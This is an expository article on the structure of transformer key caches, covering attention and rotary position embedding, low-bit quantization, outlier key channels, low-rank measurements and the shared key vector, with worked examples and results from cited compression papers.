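# Low-rank structure and outlier channels in transformer key caches

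## How attention uses keys and values, and how their structure is measured

Large language models such as Llama and Mistral are transformers, neural networks that process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and generate new text one token at a time. In each layer, attention brings information from earlier tokens into the vector for the current one. To do this, the layer computes a key vector and a value vector for every token, and the model stores both in memory, in the KV cache, while it generates text. Engineers trying to shrink this cache found that a few coordinates of the keys are far larger than the rest, and that the keys vary mostly along fewer directions than they have dimensions. Values show much less of either pattern. These patterns matter both for reducing memory use and for understanding how attention determines which earlier tokens are relevant.

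### One attention head

A layer runs several attention heads side by side, each with its own learned matrices. Let $x_i$ be the vector that represents token $i$ on entry to the layer. A head applies three linear maps to it, which yield a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i .$$

Each of these has $d$ coordinates, or channels; in Mistral-7B and Llama-2-13B, $d$ is 128. The head then takes the dot product of the current query with the key of every token up to and including the current one, and turns the results into an average of the values:

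$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt d}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{\ell \le i} e^{s_{i\ell}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j .$$

The number $s_{ij}$ is the attention score. The middle formula is the softmax, which gives the attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$, token $j$'s share of the output. Terminology varies, so an "attention score error" in one paper may not be the same quantity as in another. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (Serret, Cortinovis and colleagues, 2026) uses "attention scores" for the exponentials $e^{s_{ij}}$, while *KIVI* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method for compressing the cache, uses the term for the weights after the softmax.

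Values enter the attention output directly, but keys affect it only through their dot products with queries, so any part of a key error that is orthogonal to every query has no effect. Key errors that shift all of a query's scores by the same amount also leave its attention weights unchanged, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores.

### What the cache holds

In the prefill phase of generation, the model processes the whole prompt and computes keys and values for all its tokens. In the decoding phase, it processes one new token at a time, adds that token's key and value to the cache, and compares the new query with all the cached keys. The cache omits old queries because later steps don't use them. For each layer and key-value head, the cache consists of two matrices, $K$ and $V$, with one row per token and one column per channel. After 1,024 tokens, each matrix is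 1,024 × 128 in the two models named above.

In the original transformer design, every query head has its own key head and value head. *GQA* (2023) introduced grouped-query attention, which divides the query heads into groups and gives each group one key head and one value head. Most recent open models use it. Within each group, several sets of queries, each with a different learned projection, therefore act on the same keys.

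Grouping saves a large amount of memory. In *Tensor Decomposition of Transformer Key-Value Caches*, Krishnan and Schulz (2026) compare Mistral-7B, which has 8 key-value heads in each of 32 layers, with Llama-2-13B, which has no grouping and 40 key-value heads in each of 40 layers. Counting keys and values together, Mistral-7B stores 65,536 numbers per token and Llama-2-13B stores 409,600. At 16 bits per number, these take up about 131 and 819 kilobytes.

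Those kilobytes add up as texts get longer and as a server handles more of them at once. Liu and colleagues report that when OPT-175B, an older model with 175 billion parameters, serves 512 requests with prompts of 512 tokens and outputs of 32, the cache takes 1.2 terabytes, 3.8 times the space of the model's weights. The cache also slows generation. For every token it generates, the graphics processor has to move the whole cache from main memory to its small on-chip memory, and its arithmetic units are nearly idle during the transfer. Halving the size of the cache can therefore speed up generation as well as make room for longer contexts, which is why engineers began to measure what the cache contains.

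### Rotary position embedding

Nothing in the score formula above depends on where a token stands in the text. Most current models supply the position through rotary position embedding, or RoPE, which Su, Lu and colleagues (2021) proposed in *RoFormer*. RoPE groups the $d$ channels of each query and key into $d/2$ rotary pairs. For a token at position $t$, it rotates pair number $m$ through the angle $t\theta_m$:

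$$\rho(t\theta_m) = \begin{pmatrix} \cos t\theta_m & -\sin t\theta_m \\ \sin t\theta_m & \cos t\theta_m \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \theta_m = b^{-2m/d}, \quad m = 0, \dots, \tfrac d2 - 1 .$$

The base $b$ is typically 10,000 (*LeRoPE*, 2026), though Llama 3 uses 500,000. The first pair turns by one radian per token, so it completes a circle about every six tokens. With $d = 128$, the slowest pair takes about 54,000 tokens to complete a circle if the base is 10,000, and about 2.6 million if it is 500,000.

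Write $R_t$ for the $d \times d$ matrix that performs all these rotations at position $t$. The transpose of a rotation undoes it, and successive rotations add their angles, so the dot product of a rotated query at position $i$ and a rotated key at position $j$ is

$$(R_i q_i)^\top (R_j k_j) = q_i^\top R_i^\top R_j\, k_j = q_i^\top R_{j-i}\, k_j .$$

The score depends on the two positions only through their difference $j - i$, so the same query and key give the same score at positions 5 and 3 as at positions 1,005 and 1,003. The dot product is also a sum of one term per rotary pair, a form that Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) use in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*. Each term is the length of the query's part times the length of the key's part times the cosine of the angle between them, and that angle shifts by $\theta_m$ for each token of distance.

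Su and colleagues listed as an advantage of RoPE that the dependence between tokens decays with distance. Barbero and colleagues dispute that this holds in general. They reproduce the decay when all queries and keys are the same all-ones vector, but when queries and keys are independent Gaussian vectors, the expected score is zero at every distance. They also prove that for any query and any chosen distance, some key makes the attention weight peak at that distance. The decay therefore depends on an assumption about the queries and keys that trained models need not satisfy.

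How to read a measurement of keys depends on which channels RoPE pairs and on whether the keys were measured before or after rotation. *Dynamic Positional Attention Modulation for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a form of RoPE that splits the head into two halves and rotates channel $i$ of one half together with channel $i$ of the other, whereas textbook accounts pair neighbouring channels. In a head of 128 channels, numbered from zero, this pairs channel 10 with channel 74, so two tall stripes 64 channels apart in a plot of key magnitudes may be a single rotary pair. A cache can store pre-RoPE keys and rotate them at every read, or store post-RoPE keys, which have already been rotated. The two versions have the same length in every rotary pair but can differ in almost everything else. RoPE does not rotate values, so this distinction does not apply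 to them.

### Rounding to a few bits

The most direct way to shrink the cache is quantization, which means storing each number with fewer bits. Liu and colleagues use round-to-nearest quantization. For a group $X$ of numbers and a budget of $B$ bits each,

$$Q(X) = \operatorname{round}\!\left(\frac{X - z}{s}\right), \qquad X' = s\,Q(X) + z, \qquad z = \min X, \quad s = \frac{\max X - \min X}{2^B - 1} .$$

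All entries in a group share the zero-point $z$ and the scale $s$, and the model recovers $X'$ when it reads the cache. Two bits allow four evenly spaced levels, from the smallest number in the group to the largest. Rounding moves each entry by at most half the spacing between levels, but the largest and smallest entries set that spacing for the whole group.

Much therefore depends on which numbers share a scale. Per-token quantization gives each token its own scale, which covers the channels of that token's key. Per-channel quantization gives each channel its own scale, which covers many tokens. Take four keys with four channels each:

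$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 10 & -1 & 1 & -1 \\ 10 & 1 & -1 & -1 \\ 10 & -1 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first column is an exaggerated example of an outlier channel, one whose magnitude far exceeds that of the head's other channels for nearly all tokens. Liu and colleagues observed such channels in real keys. If the second row is rounded to two bits with one scale for the token, its range of −1 to 10 gives the levels −1, 2.67, 6.33 and 10, and the entry 1 becomes 2.67. With one scale per channel, the second column ranges only from −1 to 1, and its entries are all recovered exactly. The first column is constant, so it can be recovered from its zero-point alone.

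The survey *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (Jokar, 2026) uses the crest factor to measure the effect of such large entries. The crest factor is the largest magnitude in a group divided by the group's root-mean-square. Each time it doubles, the ratio of signal to rounding noise falls by about 6 decibels, which is roughly how much one extra bit would raise it. The crest factor cannot exceed the square root of the group size. The second row of $K$ has a crest factor of 1.97, just under its limit of 2, while the limit for a group of 128 channels is 11.3.

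Per-channel scales could remedy this, but they are awkward to use during generation because keys arrive one token at a time and each scale covers many tokens. The method of Liu and colleagues keeps up to 128 recent tokens at full precision until there are enough to form groups. Chips with native four-bit arithmetic impose a stricter constraint. *BitDecoding-FP4* (2026) explains that these chips compute a score as a dot product across the channels of one token and apply one scale to each slice of 16 or 32 channels, so each scale must cover several channels of a single token's key. An outlier channel then coarsens the grid for every other channel in its slice, unless a transformation removes the outlier first.

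### Counting dimensions

A separate approach to compression stores each key as a combination of fewer than $d$ directions. Whether this can work depends on how the keys spread out in their $d$-dimensional space. The usual tool is principal component analysis (PCA). One subtracts the mean key, forms the $d \times d$ covariance matrix, and finds its eigenvectors, the principal components. The eigenvalue $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the keys along component $j$. Singhania, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Loki*, applied PCA separately to every layer and head of 11 models and recorded the rank at 90% variance:

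$$\text{rank at } 90\% = \min\Big\{ r : \sum_{j=1}^{r} \lambda_j \ \ge\ 0.9 \sum_{j=1}^{d} \lambda_j \Big\}.$$

The singular value decomposition (SVD) does a similar job for the matrix as it stands. It factors $K$ as $U \Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ have orthonormal columns and $\Sigma$ holds the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ on its diagonal. By the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, keeping the $r$ largest singular values gives the best approximation $K_r$ of rank $r$, and its relative error is

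$$\frac{\lVert K - K_r \rVert_F}{\lVert K \rVert_F} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{j>r} \sigma_j^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}} ,$$

where the Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. For centred keys the $\sigma_j^2$ are proportional to the $\lambda_j$, and one can convert between the two measures. Ninety percent of the variance corresponds to a relative error of about 32%. An error of 10% requires 99% of the variance, a far stricter demand, so a rank from one paper can look much lower than a rank from another merely because the thresholds differ. Liu and colleagues use "relative error" in yet another sense: they divide the error by the original entry by entry before taking the norm, which lets entries near zero dominate the result.

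The ordinary mathematical rank is of no help here. Krishnan and Schulz found that the keys of every head they examined already use all 128 available directions, so compression has to exploit how fast the singular values fall. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *KV-CoRE*, summarise the whole curve with the effective rank. They divide each singular value by the sum of all of them to get shares $p_j$, and compute

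$$\operatorname{erank}(K) = \exp\Big(-\sum_j p_j \ln p_j\Big).$$

The effective rank equals the full rank when all singular values are equal and approaches 1 when one dominates. Dividing it by the full rank gives the normalized effective rank, which can be compared across matrices of different sizes.

The small matrix $K$ has singular values 20, 2, 2 and 2. The first accounts for 97% of the sum of squares, so one direction is enough to pass a 90% threshold, and the effective rank is 2.2. Subtracting the mean key (10, 0, 0, 0) sets the first column to zero and leaves three equal singular values. The rank at 90% variance is then 3, the most that four centred keys can have. The same keys therefore count as nearly one-dimensional or as maximally spread out, depending on whether the mean is subtracted. Chen and colleagues keep the mean and join all heads of a layer into one matrix, whereas Singhania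 and colleagues use the covariance of each head, which subtracts the mean, so their numbers are not directly comparable. For pre-RoPE keys, the mean is called the shared key vector (*CarrierKV* (2026) calls it the carrier vector), and what remains of a key after subtracting it is called the key residual.

### Why large channels and low rank are different properties

Keys can have outlier channels without being low-rank, and they can be low-rank without having outlier channels. For example, if a head's 128 key channels vary independently, 127 with the same standard deviation and one with ten times that, the head has an outlier channel, but it takes 106 of the 128 principal components to reach 90% of the variance. Conversely, four keys that are 1, −1, 2 and −2 times the vector (1, 1, 1, 1) have rank one, but all four channels are equally large.

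The difference is that a large channel is a fact about the coordinate axes, while singular values do not depend on the axes at all. A Hadamard rotation shows this. It is a fixed orthogonal transform whose matrix $H$ has entries of equal magnitude, so it mixes all channels evenly. For four channels the entries are ±½, and applying it to the matrix above gives

$$KH = \begin{pmatrix} 6.5 & 4.5 & 4.5 & 4.5 \\ 4.5 & 6.5 & 4.5 & 4.5 \\ 4.5 & 4.5 & 6.5 & 4.5 \\ 4.5 & 4.5 & 4.5 & 6.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

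No channel stands out any more, and two-bit rounding with a per-token scale now preserves each row (exactly, because the example uses round numbers). The singular values are still 20, 2, 2 and 2. The rotation can also create an outlier channel in keys that had none. For example, it turns the vector (1, 1, 1, 1) into (2, 0, 0, 0).

Rotating the keys by $H$ leaves attention scores unchanged if the queries are rotated too, because $(Hq)\cdot(Hk) = q \cdot k$. Singhania and colleagues prove this for the rotation onto principal components and point out that any orthogonal matrix would work. A Hadamard rotation and RoPE do not commute, and *Interface-Aware KV Cache Quantization for Dense On-Chip NVM in Long-Context LLM Decoding* (2026) applies the Hadamard rotation after RoPE because the reverse order would require undoing it every time a key is read. According to *FLAMIA* (2026), flattening outliers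 by rotation helps when many channels share a coarse scale but hurts when the scales are already fine enough to isolate the outlier, because the rotation then spreads the outlier into every group.

RoPE is also orthogonal, but it applies a different rotation at each position, so the guarantee no longer holds. Consider a single rotary pair in which four successive tokens all have the pre-RoPE key (1, 0). The singular values are 2 and 0, since one direction spans all four keys, and the first channel holds all the magnitude. If the pair rotates by a quarter turn per token, the post-RoPE keys are (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Both singular values are now $\sqrt 2$, and the two channels are equally large on average. Singhania and colleagues measured higher ranks after RoPE in most of their models. How much a given head changes depends on which rotary pairs hold its large entries. The fastest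 pair completes a full turn within seven tokens, while the slowest, at the usual base of 10,000, turns by less than seven degrees over a thousand tokens.

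## A few key channels are far larger than the others

Early in 2024, two groups working separately on cache compression found that a few channels in cached keys were much larger than the rest. Liu and colleagues plotted the key and value caches of Llama-2-13B and Falcon-7B at several layers. In the keys, the same few channels were very large across tokens, while the values had no obvious outliers. *KVQuant* (2024) has similar plots for LLaMA-7B on a sample of about 2,000 tokens from Wikipedia. A few key channels stood out clearly before RoPE, but less consistently after RoPE, which mixes the two channels of each pair.

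Earlier work on quantization had found large entries in fixed columns of other activations (the vectors that pass between a model's layers), and both papers present the large key channels as a further case of this. They added the finding that keys differ from values in this respect, which has implications for how to round each half of the cache.

### What one large channel does to the small ones

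The last channel of the key (0.2, −0.3, 0.1, 8.0) is an outlier. If we round this key to two bits with one scale for all four channels, the range runs from −0.3 to 8.0, so the levels are 2.77 apart, at −0.3, 2.47, 5.23 and 8.0. Rounding keeps the outlier at 8.0 but maps the other three entries to −0.3. The query (1, −1, 1, 0) has a zero in the outlier channel, yet its dot product with the key changes from 0.6 to −0.3.

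Suppose instead that each channel has its own scale, and that over the tokens in a group, the first three channels each range from −0.5 to 0.5 and the fourth ranges from 7.9 to 8.2. The first three channels have levels at −0.5, −0.17, 0.17 and 0.5, so their entries round to 0.17, −0.17 and 0.17, and the dot product is 0.5. The fourth channel's levels are only 0.1 apart, and 8.0 is again stored exactly. The rounding error now depends on a channel's range over tokens. A channel that is always close to 8 has a narrow range, so it is no harder to store than a small one.

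### Effects on error and accuracy

Liu and colleagues compared the two schemes over all layers and heads of Llama-2-13B. The relative error of the keys was 13.67 with per-token scales and 4.55 with per-channel scales. For the attention weights, it was 47.00 and 9.60, respectively. These numbers should be read with some caution, because entries near zero dominate this kind of relative error and most attention weights are tiny.

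Task accuracy is better evidence. The authors rounded every key and value in the cache and tested the models on CoQA, a benchmark of questions asked in conversation. Both two-bit columns in the table below use per-token scales for values, so they differ only in how the keys are treated.

| Model | 16 bits | 2 bits, keys per token | 2 bits, keys per channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 63.88 | 39.88 | 59.08 |
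| Llama-2-13B | 66.37 | 52.93 | 63.53 |
| Mistral-7B | 67.40 | 54.55 | 61.65 |
| Falcon-7B | 59.83 | 25.72 | 43.93 |

Per-channel scales for the keys help in all four models. If anything, the comparison favors per-token scales, because each token's channels are split into groups of 32 with a separate scale for each group. An outlier in a 128-channel head could therefore reduce the precision of only its own group, a quarter of the head.

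Llama-2-13B scored 2.88 when both keys and values had per-channel scales, and 2.80 with keys per token and values per channel, so the gain depends on leaving the values per token. (A converted text version of the paper mislabels the best row of one table as per-token for both. The fuller table and the prose agree that the best setting is keys per channel and values per token.)

The number of bits also matters. At four bits, per-token scales for both keys and values gave Llama-2-13B a CoQA score of 66.73, no worse than the original. Four bits provide sixteen levels, which leave enough resolution for the small channels even when an outlier stretches the range, at least for this task. At two bits, per-channel scales are not always enough. On GSM8K, a set of multi-step school mathematics problems, the same model's score fell from 22.67 to 12.21 with per-channel keys and to 4.55 with per-token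 keys. Leaving the most recent tokens unrounded brought the score back up to 20.77.

*KVQuant* measures the effect by perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns more probability to the words that come next. At three bits on LLaMA-7B, switching the keys from per-token to per-channel scales, while keeping the values per token, lowered perplexity on Wikipedia text by 3.82. Values did not benefit in this way from per-channel scales. Rounding the keys before RoPE instead of after lowered perplexity by a further 0.82, as expected if the rotation widens the range of the outlier channels.

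The method also sets the key scales from sample text and then applies them to new text. This would work badly if the large channels or their ranges changed much from one text to the next. Three-bit quantization with these scales and several other refinements, including storing the most extreme 1% of entries separately, raised perplexity by less than 0.1 on LLaMA, Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral models.

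### Queries have large channels too

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *No Token Left Behind*, plotted queries and keys for several layers of Llama-2-7b-chat and found outlier channels in both. They describe these channels as present throughout the model, with positions that stay the same within a sequence. They also observed that RoPE duplicates the outliers, as expected, since it rotates channels in pairs.

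Large query channels matter because the dot product multiplies the error in each key channel by the query's entry in that channel. A key error of 0.1 changes the dot product by 0.1 if the query's entry is 1, and by 2 if it is 20. Key accuracy therefore matters more in channels where the query's entries are large, whatever the size of the keys.

Yang and colleagues used the queries to make the keys easier to round. For each channel $c$ they computed

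$$b_c = \sqrt{\frac{\max |q_c|}{\max |k_c|}} ,$$

with both maxima taken over the prompt, and then multiplied the keys by $b_c$ and divided the queries by it. The two factors cancel in the dot product. The largest key entry in the channel becomes $\sqrt{\max|q_c| \cdot \max|k_c|}$, so the queries, which the method stores at full precision, take over part of the magnitude. If a channel reaches 16 in the keys and 1 in the queries, both maxima become 4. If it reaches 16 in both, nothing changes, so balancing cannot flatten a channel that is equally large on both sides.

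Balancing flattened the large channels enough to improve accuracy on line retrieval, in which the model has to look up one entry in a long list of random strings. The 20% of tokens judged most important stayed at high precision, and the rest were rounded to two bits with per-token scales. Balancing raised accuracy from 64.0% to 92.6%, while the cache grew from 32% to 33% of its original size. At three bits, accuracy was already 100% without balancing.

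The queries in a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B, show the same unevenness. *Tailoring the Quantization Space for 1-Bit KV Cache Compression* (Cheong, Son and Yoo, 2026) plots the query channels that act on one key head in layer 15, over 2,048 tokens. Several have much larger ranges than the others. The plot covers only one head, so it doesn't show how common this is, but weighting the rounding of each key channel by the size of the queries consistently reduced errors in the attention scores across the model's layers.

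### Tokens that break the pattern

Per-channel rounding works best when an outlier channel is large for every token. In *Accurate KV Cache Quantization with Outlier Tokens Tracing*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2025) examined a head in layer 10 of LLaMA-2-7B-chat while the model answered a question about Socrates. In an outlier channel, most tokens had large entries of similar size, but a handful had entries near zero.

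One experiment measured how rare these tokens are in the largest channel of a neighbouring head by running the model on 13 collections of long texts. The channel's range over the first 1,024 tokens was divided into ten equal parts. In every collection, between 86% and 92% of tokens fell in the seventh, eighth and ninth parts, and six to nine tokens, fewer than 1%, fell in the lowest four.

Even a few tokens can do damage because they set one end of the range. In the worked example, the fourth channel ran from 7.9 to 8.2. If a token with an entry of 0.5 joins the group, the levels become 0.5, 3.07, 5.63 and 8.2. The entries 7.9, 8.0 and 8.1 all become 8.2, so the channel no longer distinguishes between those tokens. In the measured head, leaving out the low tokens would narrow the range by roughly 40%.

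To fix this, they keep a small pool of such tokens at full precision. The tokens are easy to find because their keys are small overall, not only in the outlier channels. With a two-bit cache, LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct solved 62.09% of GSM8K problems when the pool was empty, 71.80% when it held one token and 72.55% when it held three, so most of the gain came from the first token. Without rounding, the model solved 74.91%. The gain also depends on which tokens are kept. Of the selection rules they compared, keeping the tokens with the largest keys gave the largest error in the attention output. They left the pool empty in the first two layers, which had no outlier tokens.

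The unusual tokens also appear in newer models. Su, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *OScaR*, ran a prompt of four short sentences about the seasons through Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3-8B. In each model, a few tokens had unusually short queries, keys and values, and the same tokens acted as attention sinks. A token with a short key can receive a lot of attention because a key near zero gives a score near zero, which is the highest score available if the query's scores with all other keys are negative.

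*OScaR* derives a lower bound on the damage from such tokens. If the longest key in a group has norm $a$ and the shortest has norm $b$, then under a standard model of rounding noise the mean squared error per key is at least about

$$\frac{(a-b)^2}{12\,(2^B-1)^2}$$

for a budget of $B$ bits. At two bits the denominator is 108, and at four bits it is 2,700, which helps to explain why the problem becomes serious only under strong compression.

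In experiments, rescaling all keys to the same norm to remove the difference in length rarely helped and often made results worse. An ordinary key has most of its length in the outlier channels, whereas an outlier token's key has small entries that are fairly even across channels. Stretching the outlier token's key to normal length therefore makes its entries unusually large in channels where ordinary keys are close to zero. The method applies a Hadamard rotation to spread out the outlier channels before rescaling.

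*KVQuant* had already found that keeping only the first token at full precision improved perplexity, especially at two bits. It attributes this to the large attention weight on that token, which makes the model sensitive to any error in it. The later work suggests a second reason: the token's small key widens the quantization range for its neighbours. *KVQuant*'s experiment cannot separate the two effects, because it also ignored the first token when setting the scales.

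### Newer models and the definition of an outlier

Papers from 2026 still describe keys as having a few very large channels, but some rely on the 2024 measurements. *BitDecoding-FP4* cites Liu and colleagues and *KVQuant* for the pattern, and Cheong and colleagues also cite earlier work for outliers in the keys. *OScaR* plots key magnitudes and describes a small set of channels with disproportionately large entries. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) selects outlier channels in eleven models, including members of the Qwen-2.5, LLaMA-3.1 and Gemma-2 families. *VAR-Q* (2026) also found the pattern in transformers that generate images and video.

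These papers do not all mean the same thing by an outlier channel:

| Source | Models | How it identifies an outlier channel |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Llama-2-13B, Falcon-7B | Very large entries in a plot, for nearly all tokens |
| *KVQuant* | LLaMA-7B | Larger average magnitude than the other channels |
| Su and colleagues, 2025 | LLaMA-2-7B-chat | For the count of unusual tokens, the largest channel of the head |
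| *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* | Eleven language models | Top 5% of channels by activation magnitude |
| *VAR-Q* | Image and video generators | Top *p*% of channels by largest absolute entry, with *p* varying by experiment |

A rule that selects a fixed top percentage of channels always selects some, even in a head where all channels are about equally large. It is a reasonable way to choose channels for an experiment, but it can't show that a model has outliers. The ranking also depends on the statistic used. If channels are ranked by their largest entry, one extreme token is enough to put a channel at the top even when its average magnitude is ordinary.

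A better test is whether the same channels are largest for different inputs. For the generators it studies, *VAR-Q* takes the top 1% of key channels for one prompt and counts how many are also in the top 1% for every prompt in a set of ten. Between 53% and 62% were, whereas a random choice of channels would give almost none. For value channels, the share was 7% to 14%. Adding just a second prompt removed about two thirds of the value channels but only about a fifth of the key channels.

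### From the weights to the large channels

If the same key channels are large whatever the prompt, the cause probably lies in the model's learned weights. *VAR-Q* follows the computation of a key step by step to find out where. In the notation used earlier, and with a normalization step that some models apply to keys, the computation is

$$k_t = R_t \big( \gamma \odot \operatorname{RMSNorm}(W_K x_t) \big) .$$

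The model first multiplies the input by the key projection $W_K$. Channel $c$ of the output is the dot product of row $c$ of $W_K$ with the input, so a channel whose row has a large norm tends to have large entries. In the models studied, the row norms were heavy-tailed, with a few much larger than the rest. Next, RMSNorm divides the key by its root-mean-square. This leaves the relative sizes of the channels unchanged, but the model then multiplies each channel by its own learned gain $\gamma_c$, which can enlarge some channels more than others. Finally, RoPE rotates the channels in pairs.

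Each step was tested for how well it predicts which channels become outliers. Channels were ranked using the steps included so far, and recall was computed as the share of the actual top 1% that the prediction found. Random guessing would find 1% of them.

- The row norms of $W_K$ alone found 35% to 42% of the outlier channels.
- Adding the gain $\gamma$ raised the recall, by an amount that the paper plots but does not state in its text.
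- The full chain, with RoPE, reached 55 to 63 times the random rate, or 55% to 63%.

The row norms of the value projection $W_V$ predicted only 5% to 6% of the outlier value channels, which fits the finding that value outliers change from prompt to prompt. For keys, the share of outlier channels that the weights predict is close to the share that persists over ten prompts. The simplest explanation is that these are largely the same channels, though similar percentages don't prove it.

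The remaining two fifths or so must depend partly on the input. Row norms ignore direction, and a short row can still produce a large entry if it lines up with a strong component of the input. *BitDecoding-FP4* makes a related distinction for language models, between a constant offset in each key channel and spikes that vary from token to token. Subtracting the shared key vector removes the offset but leaves the spikes.

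It is uncertain how far the recall figures apply to language models. *VAR-Q* computed them on image and video generators, and its experiment on LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct deletes outlier channels without tracing them to the weights. Models such as Llama 2 and Llama 3 also don't normalize keys, so a normalization gain can't contribute to their large channels.

The generators also differ in that they produce a whole image scale or video frame at a time, and the size of their keys shifts sharply from one such block to the next. Giving each channel its own quantization scale still helped. In the image generator Infinity-2B, it cut the relative error of four-bit keys from 24.0%, with a single scale for the whole cache, to 12.1%. Giving each channel a new scale for every block reduced the error further, to 10.0%. With such per-block scales, rounding keys after RoPE worked slightly better than rounding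 them before in a video generator at six bits, the reverse of *KVQuant*'s result. A likely reason is that all tokens in a frame share the same rotation along the time axis, so RoPE does little to widen the range within a group. In text, every token has its own position and so its own rotation.

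## The vector shared by all keys in a head

A channel can be large in magnitude for every token because its entries all lie near 8, or because they jump between 8 and −8 from one token to the next. A plot of magnitudes looks the same in both cases, but only the channel that stays near 8 has a large mean.

The outlier channels Liu and colleagues described in 2024 appear to be mostly constant across tokens. In the channel where Su and colleagues counted the unusual tokens, most entries lay 60% to 90% of the way up the range. If the bottom of that range is close to zero, as it was in the neighbouring head they plotted, a single constant accounts for at least 96% of the summed squares of those entries.

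### Splitting each key into a constant and a residual

Let $c$ be the mean of a head's pre-RoPE keys, which is the shared key vector. The key at position $t$ is then

$$k_t = c + r_t ,$$

where $r_t$ is the key residual. The residuals average to zero, so the cross terms vanish when one averages the squared lengths over $n$ tokens:

$$\frac1n \sum_t \lVert k_t \rVert^2 = \lVert c \rVert^2 + \frac1n \sum_t \lVert r_t \rVert^2 .$$

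The left side is the energy of the keys, and the two terms on the right are the parts from $c$ and from the residuals. The same split applies to a single channel: if its entries have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the constant accounts for a share $\mu^2/(\mu^2+\sigma^2)$ of its energy. That share is more than 99.9% for a channel that ranges from 7.9 to 8.2, and zero for one that ranges evenly from −0.5 to 0.5. The steady outlier channels therefore produce the largest entries of $c$.

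*CarrierKV* measures the split on text from PG19, a collection of books, in four models: Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B. In these models, $c$ accounts for 61% to 73% of the key energy, and the remaining 27% to 39% contains everything that distinguishes one token's key from another's.

A few tokens are enough to estimate $c$. If the residuals of different tokens were independent, the squared error of a mean over $n$ keys would be the residual energy divided by $n$. With residuals at 30% of the energy, the error would be about 2% of the energy with 16 tokens and 0.06% with 512. The method averages the keys of up to 512 prompt tokens, skipping the first, which is an attention sink. With 16 tokens, it loses only a little more accuracy.

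*TriAttention* (2026), another paper on cache compression, also reports that pre-RoPE queries and keys concentrate around centres away from the origin in most heads, and that the concentration is stable across positions and input texts. It uses the mean resultant length, which is the length of the mean vector divided by the mean length of the vectors:

$$R = \frac{\lVert \mathbb{E}[q] \rVert}{\mathbb{E}[\lVert q \rVert]} .$$

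$R$ is 1 if all the vectors point the same way and 0 if their directions cancel. In Qwen3-8B it approaches 1 for the vast majority of heads. This is closer to the energy figures than it appears, because $R$ is a ratio of lengths rather than squared lengths. An energy share of 61% implies an $R$ of at least 0.78, and a share of 73% implies at least 0.85.

### Two clusters instead of one cloud

A common explanation treats attention as a soft nearest-neighbour lookup. In this explanation, queries and keys form overlapping clouds around the origin, and most pairs are nearly orthogonal, as random vectors in 128 dimensions are. A query matches a relevant token because it points in nearly the same direction as that token's key, so their dot product is large and positive.

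Wertheimer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* that this picture is wrong for models with RoPE. They ran Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gemma-7B and OLMo-7B on Wikipedia text and recorded queries and keys just before and after the rotation in the same run, because running the models without RoPE would have compounded errors from layer to layer. They then averaged cosine similarities over heads and layers. Before RoPE, the averages were generally close to 1 between two keys and between two queries, and slightly negative between queries and keys. The paper plots these averages but does not tabulate them.

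Singular values support the same conclusion. In Llama 3, the first singular direction of a head's queries or keys accounts for over 75% of their energy on average, and for individual heads it ranges from about half to nearly all. Together with the high cosines within each cluster, this implies that each cluster is a compact cloud some distance from the origin. If the points were instead stretched along a line through the origin, many pairs would point in opposite directions and have negative cosines. The 75% figure is also consistent with *CarrierKV*'s measurement on other models, because $c$'s share of the energy can never exceed that of the best single direction.

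If keys lie on one side of the origin and queries roughly on the other, most dot products are negative, and a pair can count as a match when its dot product is only zero. This is equivalent to the usual case, where matches have large positive dot products, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Scores of 0, 0 and 5 give the third token 99% of the weight, and so do scores of −5, −5 and 0.

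The equivalence also means that $c$ can't affect the weights just by being large. Leaving RoPE aside, the dot product of a query with the key at position $t$ is

$$q \cdot k_t = q \cdot c + q \cdot r_t .$$

The shared vector $c$ adds the same term, $q \cdot c$, to every key's score, so the term cancels in the softmax. It affects attention only if some key lacks $c$, as the first token's key usually does. Wertheimer and colleagues found that this key has an unusually small norm, so subtracting $c$ from it leaves a residual close to $-c$. When the head's queries and keys point in roughly opposite directions, the other keys have negative scores by default, and the first token's near-zero score is the highest. When the head retrieves something, it shifts weight from the first token to the matching key. With RoPE, $q \cdot c$ also varies with distance, so the head favors some positions over others.

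Not all models have opposed clusters. In *Attention Under Bounded Key-Query Similarity*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) computed the cosine between the mean query and the mean key at four layers of three newer models. Their plots of individual pairs use vectors after RoPE and leave out the first key, and they presumably computed the means the same way.

| Model | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 24 |
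|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.58 | −0.73 | −0.68 | −0.69 |
| Ministral 3 8B | −0.72 | −0.63 | −0.61 | −0.66 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.07 | −0.15 | 0.02 | −0.14 |

In Llama and Ministral the two means point in clearly opposed directions. In Qwen3 8B they are nearly orthogonal, although *TriAttention* found tight clusters in the same model and *CarrierKV* found a large $c$. Every model tested so far has clusters away from the origin, but the clusters don't point in opposed directions in all of them.

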